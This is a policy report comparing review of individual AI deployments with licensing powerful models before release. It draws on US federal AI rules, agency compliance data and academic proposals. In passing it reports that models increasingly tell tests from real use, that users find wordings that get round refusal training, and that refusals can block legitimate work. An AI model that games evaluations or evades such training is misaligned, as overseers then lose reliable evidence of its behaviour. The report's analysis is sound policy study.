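# Reviewing AI releases and deployments one by one, compared with licensing the technology

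## What is decided when an AI model is released, deployed or licensed

Governments set rules for building, selling and using artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the dispute about these rules concerns who or what they should apply to. A government can regulate the AI itself, the company that builds it, or the police force, hospital or court that uses it. It can require permission beforehand or step in after something has gone wrong. Public debate tends not to distinguish between these choices. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that lawmakers in the American states introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with faked videos, biased hiring software or AI that escapes its maker's control.

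Most older AI products did one job, such as scoring loan applications, that a regulator could name and test. The AI behind today's chatbots can write a children's story, draft a legal document or produce computer code. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that each of these uses raises a different concern: unsuitable material in the story, invented facts in the legal draft and security holes in the code. This kind of AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads across most of the economy for purposes its makers cannot list in advance. It is usually compared to electricity and computing.

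A *model* is the trained AI itself, before anyone builds it into a product or gives it a particular job. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. A *system* is a model together with the software, data, instructions and safeguards around it, and one model can be part of thousands of systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

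*Release* means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to selected partners, to customers online or as a download. *Deployment* means using a system for a particular task in a particular organisation. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act has a similar pair of terms. A company "places on the market" a model or a system when it first makes it available, and "puts into service" a system when it supplies it for first use. Only the definition of putting into service mentions an intended purpose. Outside the Act, many people use "deploy" to mean both release and deployment.

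### One model, from training to use

Suppose that a company, Larkfield, builds a general-purpose model named Heron. Neither exists, but the steps are the usual ones.

Larkfield's staff collect and clean a very large amount of text and images. They then run pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A second round of training makes Heron better at following instructions and at particular kinds of work. Larkfield alone decides whether to start. Its managers know their budget, their data and roughly how much computing they will use. They know much less about what the model will be able to do because, as Bengio and colleagues note, new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A mistake at this point is easy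 to undo, because the company can stop the run or delete the weights, though it loses money and time.

If Heron comes out at or near the highest level of ability that any general-purpose model has reached, it is a *frontier model*. That definition is awkward for a statute because the frontier moves. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law reproduced in the AGORA archive, instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later rounds of training. The law also requires a state agency to consider every year whether the definition needs changing. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, directs the head of the National Security Agency to set a federal threshold using classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. Larkfield can therefore work out whether Heron will cross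 California's threshold before training starts, but the federal test can't be run until there is a model to test.

Larkfield's own engineers are Heron's first users. They might have it write code or help build the next model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that AI companies use only internally. California requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Larkfield can end internal use at any time, but it would be harder to remove the code that Heron has already written into other products.

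The next step is a limited release. Larkfield lets a few partners send requests to Heron over the internet while the weights stay on computers Larkfield controls. It picks the partners itself, perhaps with a government's help, as the 2026 order allows in the United States. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this kind of gradual release because the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a problem turns up. The partners also bring their own data and unusual requests, so Larkfield learns things that its laboratory tests did not show.

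Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release into six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, access through other people's software, downloadable, and fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that in this and related schemes, developers choose the level for their own products. Larkfield makes this choice with incomplete knowledge, because results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but released them with extra safeguards.

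Whether Larkfield can reverse a public release of Heron depends almost entirely on the form of the release. If customers reach Heron through Larkfield's own service, the company can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes *open weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, then anyone can download, run and change Heron, and Larkfield cannot recall the copies. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that models running on a user's own machines are also hard or impossible to monitor. It adds that a model anyone may download can still be out of reach for most people, because running a large one takes a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips.

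Suppose a police force, a hospital and a court now adopt Heron. They are unlikely to use the bare model. A software firm will usually give Heron extra training or build it into a product first. Say that the police force buys a system that drafts incident reports from body-camera recordings, the hospital one that summarises patients' records for ward doctors, and the court one that condenses long filings for judges. The police chief, the hospital's managers and the court's administrators each sign a contract. An outside authority may also have a say. This is often a *sector regulator*, an authority responsible for one field, such as medical devices or policing, whatever technology is used there.

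These buyers know the task, the staff and the people the system will affect, which Larkfield could not. Once the task is fixed, they can also measure performance by running the system on past cases with known answers and counting the errors. Wang and colleagues describe this as the normal method for AI built for one task, and explain that it has no real equivalent for a general-purpose model taken alone, because there is no single job to score. But the buyers don't know what went into Heron's training or what the firm in between has changed.

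A hospital can easily switch off an AI system that summarizes patient records, but that doesn't repair harm the system has already caused. A doctor may have acted on a summary that left out an allergy, and an allergic reaction can't be undone. A judge may have ruled on a filing that an AI system condensed badly, and that ruling can be reopened only if someone notices the error. A promise that a deployment is "reversible" often means only that the system can be switched off.

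### What a licence can attach to

*Licensing* forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, stresses in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a licence shuts out anyone without one and also imposes duties on its holders. As an early example, he cites a 1552 statute in which the English Parliament required licences for alehouses to deal with the "abuses and disorders" inside them.

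The permission can attach to quite different things:

| Who or what needs permission | Familiar example | What the authority examines | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A driver | One individual's skill and conduct | A licence for the officer or doctor who operates a system |
| A product | A new medicine | Test results for the thing itself | Permission to release Heron |
| A use | A fireworks display in a public park | Place, time, purpose and precautions | Permission for the police to run one live face-recognition search |
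| A company | A bank | Management, money and internal controls | Permission for Larkfield to build frontier models at all |

One agency can both license the use of a technology and certify products. The US Federal Communications Commission has more than three million licences in force for the use of radio frequencies, held by broadcasters, phone companies and amateurs. It also sets technical standards for any device that gives off a radio signal, so it had to certify Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy, though nobody needed a licence to own one.

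"Licensing AI" can mean any row of the table, and people who call for it do not always say which. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". An "effort" could be a model, a company or a single training run. Some researchers mean the training run. LawAI describes a proposal under which companies that rent out computing power would need to see government approval before allowing training above a set size, and compares it to licensing in aerospace and nuclear energy. European law already requires a licence for one kind of use. Under Recital 35 of the AI Act, police who want to identify people in public places from live camera images, or by similar means, should get specific authorisation for each use, in principle beforehand, with exceptions for urgent cases.

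From here on, *licensing* on its own means licensing a model as a product, which means nobody may release it until a public authority has agreed. *Approval regulation* is the version in which the authority bases its decision on required tests, as it does with new medicines. This report uses the full name for a licence that covers a person, a use or a company.

### Discrete and reviewable decisions

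Reviewing AI decision by decision presupposes that there are decisions to review. That is less obvious than it sounds.

A decision is *discrete* if it answers a bounded question on a known date and someone in particular is responsible for the answer. "May the night staff on two wards use this system to summarise records until the end of June?" is a bounded question, while "Should we use AI?" is not. A decision is *reviewable* if the decider gives reasons, somebody keeps a record, a person with a complaint can appeal, and there is a way to reverse the outcome.

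The European rule on live identification is close to a model case of reviewing deployments one by one. Under *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* of the AI Act, the police must submit a reasoned request, and a judge or an independent authority makes a binding decision. The police must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and, unless the case is urgent, registered the system in an EU database. Each case therefore has a specific question, a decision date, an identifiable decision-maker, and substantial documentation for anyone who later wants to challenge the decision.

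Some decisions about Heron are harder to review. Publishing its weights would be a discrete decision with a date and a named company, and Larkfield could explain its reasons at length, but the decision would fail the last test of reviewability because nobody could reverse it. Internal use tends to fail the test of discreteness instead. A few engineers try the model in March and the whole company depends on it by summer, though nobody decided on any particular day that it should. California's term "extensively" leaves Larkfield to judge when internal use has grown enough to count. The court has a similar problem if a single judge starts pasting filings into a public chatbot, because the court itself has not decided anything.

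Developers commonly keep adjusting a model after release, so even a careful buyer can end up using a system it never approved. A hospital that uses Heron through Larkfield's service may find that it is running a different version from the one it tested, though no one at the hospital decided to switch. A contract can address this by requiring notice of changes and a fresh test, so that the hospital makes a new decision when the model changes.

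*Deployment review* is a decision by an accountable body on whether and how one system may be used for one purpose, open to later revision. If the review continues after the first approval, with monitoring and scheduled reassessments, it is *rolling review*. For the hospital, that might mean a monthly count of errors, an error rate at which the system is switched off, and a date when the approval lapses unless renewed.

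### Where the positions part

People who favour reviewing decisions one by one think AI is too general to license as a whole. They want accountable bodies to judge particular choices, such as whether to release Heron or whether the hospital may use it, and to review each choice again as evidence comes in. Others want governments to license powerful models before release, whatever their eventual uses. Still others prefer *entity-based regulation*, which applies rules to the company that develops AI instead of to a model or a use, and some of them would combine it with the other kinds of rules. These groups disagree about whether any authority can judge a general-purpose model before knowing what people will do with it, whether the danger lies mainly in what a model can do or in where it is used, and whether wrong decisions will be corrected in time. They also disagree about who can know enough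 to decide well: the developer, the organisation using the system, or a public authority that depends on both for its information.

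## The case for reviewing each deployment separately

People who want AI reviewed one decision at a time argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe until someone names a use for it. They also argue that the authorities that already oversee medicine, transport or finance understand those uses better than a new AI regulator would, and that whoever makes a bad decision about one use in one place can change it and learn from it.

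Two computer scientists, a programmer, a policy analyst and several law professors each make part of this case. They agree more on these claims than on what governments should do next.

### Safety depends on the use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe on its own. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords or plant harmful software. A phishing email is usually an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm lies in the attachment or the linked web page, and the model that wrote the message has access to neither. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing legitimate ones.

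Narayanan and Kapoor reason in the same way about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineers. Propagandists could use even a model that only summarised the news accurately, because true information can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

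They therefore want to put most defences outside the model, in email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses and tools that spot automated accounts. They also want anyone who assesses a release to measure its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and ordinary software. They and a large group of colleagues tried this and judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software is now old, and it is hard to reconcile with the US government's decision to define frontier models by their cyber skills.

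Jeremy Howard, a programmer who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, goes further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He describes a model as a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another and does nothing until someone connects it to something. He concludes that developing a model can't be harmful, and that governments should regulate usage instead. His description is true of a file of weights on a disk, but it is less helpful once a company's own engineers start using the model, because no sector regulator is watching at that stage.

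Some questions about how a model is used have little to do with how well it works. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, observes in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022) that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect abusive speech. He says good design can't settle whether anyone should build a particular application. A school might reasonably decide that teachers should read their pupils' essays even if the model's grades are accurate.

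Wang and colleagues add that companies could evade rules that define AI by its technical features. European rules on genetically modified crops apply to one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. They obtained commercially useful crops that may be at least as risky as genetically modified ones. A rule about what a product does to people is harder to evade by changing how the product is made.

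### Who understands the use

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, called for a dedicated agency to regulate AI. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, responded a few weeks later in *Machine Learning* (2023), a collection of articles from Competition Policy International. Algorithms trade shares, run medical devices, steer cars and set prices, so an agency that regulated all of them would need to understand financial markets, medicine, road safety and competition as well as AI. Coglianese thinks no agency could understand all of these, though he accepts that it is tempting to treat algorithms like nuclear power plants, which have their own regulator.

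Existing agencies had already started work. Without needing a licensing scheme for AI models, the US road-safety regulator had ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and in February 2023 it pressed Tesla into recalling more than 350,000 cars over safety concerns about their driver-assistance software.

Coglianese concedes that no existing agency covers some problems, such as the ill effects of social-media algorithms. He would fill these gaps one at a time, by creating a new body or giving an existing one a new duty. He also says the agencies need to build their expertise in data science, perhaps with advice from a central body.

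In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that label entire fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk". An insurer may use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms, and the risks of those two tasks may differ far more than the risks of insurance and hiring do. If so, reviews should cover individual deployments rather than whole sectors.

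A regulator who understands hospitals or financial trading may still know very little about the model. Engler would make developers hand over the model, with documents about its data and training, to any firm that builds it into a product for a high-risk field such as hiring or medicine. The firm could then test the model inside the finished product as often as it liked. Firms that use a model over the internet usually pay according to how much data they send, which discourages thorough testing. In return for the model, the firm would bear full responsibility for the results. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse. Engler also admits that his plan does nothing to stop people from using models for harassment, fake pornography or disinformation, and that it probably makes those harms "mildly worse".

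### Decisions that someone can correct

Coglianese wants regulators to treat their work on AI as "incremental and constantly provisional", partly because the usual kinds of rule fit AI badly. A regulator can't tell every firm how to design and train its algorithms, because it will almost never know enough. It could require a result instead, but "fair" and "safe" are hard to measure, and someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. The remaining option is *management-based regulation*, which governments already use for food safety and chemical plants. The firm must look for its own risks, plan how to deal with them, monitor them and keep records, while the regulator checks that the firm is doing this properly. Coglianese warns that this can become a paperwork exercise.

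Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes in the same collection that algorithms that keep learning in use make "once and done" approval obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that AI's risks are difficult to work out before deployment. They favour *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their evidence includes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but badly in hospitals.

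This argument weakens the case for deployment review as well as for licensing. If risks are hard to see in advance, a hospital's first approval is also partly a guess, and most of the value of a review must come from what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of heavy procedure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call the US government's approach to the risks of using AI "overly cautious" and repeat the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's complaint about a "procedure fetish".

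Narayanan and Kapoor, like Howard, still think that licensing would be worse, largely because its mistakes would be harder to undo. Howard argues that if only a few companies can use the most powerful models in full, they will gain an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them. A board with the final say over who may build such models would be an obvious target for capture by the industry. He suggests that this could end in the destruction of society, but his evidence falls well short of supporting that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more ordinary argument that criminals would ignore the licence, and that with fewer models on the market a single flaw would affect more products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

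Howard's modest alternative would require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before certain connections. This amounts to reviewing deployments in a small number of dangerous settings.

### When safety is a property of the model

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is *sometimes* a property of the model. He argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Telling them apart takes skill and careful thought, he said, and blanket statements that exclude either kind don't help. His reply weakens the claim that a safety question can't be answered until someone names a use, but it doesn't address the claims that existing authorities understand the uses and that they can correct their decisions.

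Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support him. They accept that a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, whatever the user intends to do with them. They first listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images. Nude images and emails therefore differ only in degree, by how much legitimate work a refusal would block.

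Biological weapons are the hardest case for deployment review, because a terrorist who downloads a model will not submit their plans to a reviewer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker still has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen without being infected and spread it, and that defences can target those steps. Their point is less reassuring if a model can help novices, which several developers could not rule out in 2025. Wang and colleagues, who generally want to regulate uses, would allow rules on the technology itself under three conditions: rules on use must be demonstrably impractical; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its costs. They discuss engineered pandemics as a possible case.

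A developer can also learn about the context of a request by checking who is making it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users through an employer or university, or with the kind of identity checks that banks make. A virologist at a known laboratory might then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. This works only while the developer controls access, so it can't help with open weights.

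### How a rolling review works

The US government has written similar rules for its agencies' own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. It does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the review requirements. Suppose the hospital that wants Heron to summarise patients' records belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces.

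The full requirements apply only if the use is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees it. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify. In health care, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, these include AI that affects diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. The VA could argue that Heron's summary isn't a principal basis for anything because doctors use their own judgement. An official would have to put that in writing to the department's chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time.

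If the use counts as high-impact, the hospital must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects what it expects to happen in practice. Larkfield is unlikely to hand over Heron's weights, but OMB lets agencies test without them, either by sending the system questions and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Staff must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of the data, the model's suitability for the job, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the cost.

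The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the assessment, and it is easy to skimp on. Doctors already miss allergies when they skim a long record at three in the morning, so the number of errors in Heron's summaries means little until someone has counted the errors doctors make without them. Agencies must also consider the effects of *not* using AI, since a reviewer who looks only for faults in the new system may reject one that would have helped. But OMB accepts "qualitative analysis" as well as numbers, so an agency can meet the requirement without counting anything.

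Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment and writes down any concerns. The reviewer has no veto, but the comments go to a named official, who signs to accept the risk. The signature records who made the decision to adopt the AI and when. OMB wants agencies to give the job of accepting risk to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose people accountable for the results of the work the AI supports.

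Approval comes with conditions. Staff need training on this particular system, and the agency must arrange suitable human oversight and, where feasible, a fail-safe. When appropriate, people affected by an AI-assisted decision should be able to get a prompt human review and to appeal. A sensible hospital would add its own conditions, such as limiting the system to two wards and having doctors check allergies against the original record.

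Once the system is running, the agency has to test it and have people review it periodically, where feasible. They should look for unforeseen problems, changes to the system, and changes in the data or in how staff use it. On the ward, a nurse might compare fifty summaries a month with the full records.

Under the memorandum, the hospital must review its assessment on a schedule it sets itself, and after any significant modification, such as Larkfield replacing Heron with a new version. It would be wise to name in advance other events that should reopen the decision, such as a serious injury, an error rate above an agreed figure, or a plan to use the system for children. OMB sets no error rate and no date on which an approval lapses, so a use can continue indefinitely if each reassessment goes well enough.

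An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. It also needs a plan to suspend a system that performs badly, and must stop using it if proper mitigation is impossible. The word "safely" matters because the hospital can't simply switch the system off if it has cut the time doctors get for reading records.

A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from these requirements if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

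Patients have little say in this. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that the 2024 memorandum required public notice in plain language and let people opt out of some uses. The 2025 version has neither requirement. It offers appeals and a chance to give feedback, but OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

### What federal agencies had done by April 2026

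Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using any AI that lacked them. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 of them what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment |
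| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for the other two uses |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
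| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update and did not reply to FedScoop |

The VA provides the best evidence that the rules changed anything. It had far more to review than the other agencies that answered, including tools that help to assess colonoscopies and breast examinations, and it withdrew four uses. A working review should sometimes lead to withdrawals, but withdrawing a use also exempts it from the requirements, and the VA may just have needed more time. Outsiders also can't tell from a completed form how carefully the reviewer checked. NASA's spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the agency's own inventory showed that two of them were unfinished.

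Homeland Security's silence is more worrying than most, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and many of the requirements dated from 2024.

The two uses that the Department of Energy relabelled were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose AI assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Such assistants are a problem for the whole approach of reviewing deployments separately, because they have no single use to review. One employee may ask the assistant to tidy up an email and another may ask it to check a safety calculation. Such deployments are not rare. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an OMB official said more than three quarters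 of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

The 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 uses of AI, leaving out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Agencies classed 12% of these uses, a little over 400, as high-impact. They excluded another 110 that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact, or about one for every four they kept in. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified these exclusions by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said that AI in government usually informs a person who then decides, which makes the principal basis very hard to identify. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making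 process at all.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop's report on the deadline describes only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy waived independent review there for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work, although it had not classed the tool as high-impact. The Department of Labor had said it expected to need no waivers. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances".

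An agency that relabels a use escapes all the requirements at once and doesn't have to renew the decision every year, so it has little reason to ask for a waiver. The low number of waivers therefore doesn't show good compliance. Anyone checking whether the rules are working should look first at the uses agencies have excluded.

Weak implementation is an old problem in the federal government. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out only some of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules, fewer than 40% of them. She expects small agencies to struggle most with the new rules. The agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out how to handle waivers when it published its compliance plan. Its staff may understand their field well but lack the time or technical skill to review an AI system.

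### Who should do the reviewing

M-25-21 has each agency review its own uses of AI. Internal reviewers know the work, can see the data and can act quickly. At the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology and purchasing, an AI safety team examines potentially high-impact uses, and requests for waivers go to a board of senior leaders. But the organisation that wants the system also decides how risky it is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem among AI developers. A company that looks hard for misuse it can't prevent may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a harmful product, so it has an incentive not to look. They would rather have outsiders lead such testing, though they caution that funding can distort outsiders' work too.

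A sector regulator is less involved in the project and can compare many organisations. If three hospitals report that summaries are leaving out allergies, it can warn the others, which no single hospital's board can do. But it can't visit every ward. Coglianese suggests that regulators use machine learning to identify the firms most likely to be treating their risk plans as a formality, and inspect those.

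An elected body could also decide. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that Congress approve major government deployments of AI. This is attractive because testing can't answer every question about a deployment. A test can measure how often a system wrongly flags benefits claims as fraudulent, but it can't determine whether the public should accept automated suspicion of claimants, and the officials who run the programme shouldn't decide that alone.

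Coglianese favours specialised agencies because he thinks they know the details of each problem better than a general legislature does, which is an objection to having Congress review each deployment. Congress also lacks the time to examine the more than 400 high-impact uses, let alone look at each one again whenever a supplier changes the model. It would have to review only the largest deployments and leave the testing and monitoring to others. And since a law is harder to change than an agency's approval, Congress would need to put an expiry date on each permission so that it came back for another vote.

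## The case for licensing powerful models before release

A deployment review covers only people who disclose what they are doing. The hospital that wants to use Heron to summarise patients' records has a contract, a named official who accepts the risk and nurses who can check the results. Supporters of licensing worry more about users with none of these safeguards. They want a public authority to decide whether Larkfield may release Heron to anyone, because they think some of a frontier model's abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands.

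### Dangers that no sector regulator covers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out this case at length. It has 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the lead authors, later told Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is sometimes a property of the model. The paper focuses on models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or escape human control. It argues that rules for particular fields, such as policing, are valuable but likely to miss some of the most serious risks.

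They argue first that developers don't know everything a model can do when they release it. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as companies put more computing power into training, but a particular skill can appear suddenly, as happened with answering questions in Farsi. (Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are.) Nobody can test for every skill, and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, people got much better answers from language models by asking them to reason step by step. If Heron is good at finding flaws in the software that runs water pumps, criminals may be among those who notice, and no water regulator will have reviewed their deployment.

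Larkfield can train Heron to refuse dangerous requests, but users of other models have found wordings that get round such training. A model's weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta announced a model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Training a leading model is expensive but running one is cheap, so far more people can afford to misuse a model than to make one.

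All this affects how much harm a late decision does. Heron's mistakes in a hospital affect one patient at a time, so somebody can count them and stop using it. The first sign that anyone has used a model for a catastrophic cyberattack may be the attack itself, and by then the weights may be on thousands of computers.

Licensing also gives the authority fewer people to watch, because only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run, while their models have millions of users. Coglianese objected to a single agency because it would have to understand every field that uses AI, but a licensing authority could leave fields such as medicine and finance to other agencies. It would still need to know about pathogens, cyberattacks and how models behave under test. Coglianese himself would create a new body where existing agencies leave a gap, and the oversight of powerful models before release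 looks like such a gap.

In 2023, the evidence for licensing was weak. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities this dangerous, and that licensing them might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk work, and only if other rules looked inadequate.

### Permission to release and permission to train

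A government could require developers to get a licence before they release a powerful model, rather than wait for them to break safety rules and then fine them, publish their names or bar them from the market. Anderljung and colleagues use "deployment" licence to mean permission to release a model widely, not permission for a particular hospital to use it. To get one, a developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards. The group's suggested standards include testing for dangerous abilities, checking whether people can control the model, and letting outside experts examine it.

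The results would determine how Heron could be released. The authority might, for example, allow its release with extra safeguards instead of simply approving or refusing it. Larkfield would keep the licence only as long as it kept complying, and it would have to repeat the risk assessment if anyone discovered something important about Heron's abilities. This kind of licence therefore also involves ongoing review, though of the model rather than any one use of it.

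Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a licence for release would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release. Staff and paid testers also use it before the public does, which blurs the line between building a model and using it. And a company may never release its model. If Larkfield kept Heron to itself, used it to design drugs and sold only the drugs, a rule about releases would never apply.

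Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested a second licence, for development. It could require a company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Governments seldom license research, but there are precedents. The United States requires a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins there must register and accept inspections. Because these duties burden small companies most, Anderljung and colleagues would let the government subsidise the cost.

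The development licence is much harder for the authority to decide on, because the model doesn't exist yet. If abilities appear as unpredictably as the group believed, officials can't work out from Larkfield's plans what Heron will be able to do. They can check whether the building is secure and whether anyone has the job of stopping the training run, so the licence is better suited to examining the company's precautions than to forecasting the model's abilities.

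### The stages of an approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) turns these ideas into a procedure based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. It is a form of approval regulation and applies to any model whose planned training will exceed a high computing threshold. Larkfield would first need a *training authorisation* from the regulator, without which the run can't lawfully begin. The authorisation covers the details of the model, the timetable, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and confirmation that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. A refusal could be expensive for a company with thousands of chips waiting, but it would come before any dangerous model exists.

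While Heron trains under monitoring, the regulator and Larkfield settle what its release will require. The regulator lists specific requirements, called the *certification basis*, and Larkfield plans a set of experiments to show that Heron meets each one. A requirement might be that Heron gives novices no real help in growing a pathogen, and the experiment might compare novices who have Heron with novices who have only a search engine. Writing the list at this stage lets Larkfield know the standard before it has a finished product to defend, but it also means the regulator must decide what to ask about before anyone has seen the final model.

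After training, Larkfield has to show the regulator that Heron meets each requirement. If the regulator agrees, it issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of lawful release and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. If Heron fails, Larkfield may not release it, though the company could presumably add safeguards or train the model further and apply again.

After a refusal at this stage, Heron's weights would still be on Larkfield's computers, and the engineers who had spent months on the model would have good reasons to use it. The first of the five implementation challenges in *Certified Safe* is that a company may use a model without permission, for instance internally. The authorisation and the monitoring help, because the regulator at least knows that the model exists. But enforcing a refusal would take inspectors or whistleblowers inside the company, and *Certified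 Safe* recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

The FAA's record is the report's main evidence that such a system can work. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. The death count excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Approval lowers the risk of a bad product, but regulators can end up endorsing one. It is also unclear how closely a general-purpose model resembles an aircraft or a medicine.

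### Uses that are unlawful until someone justifies them

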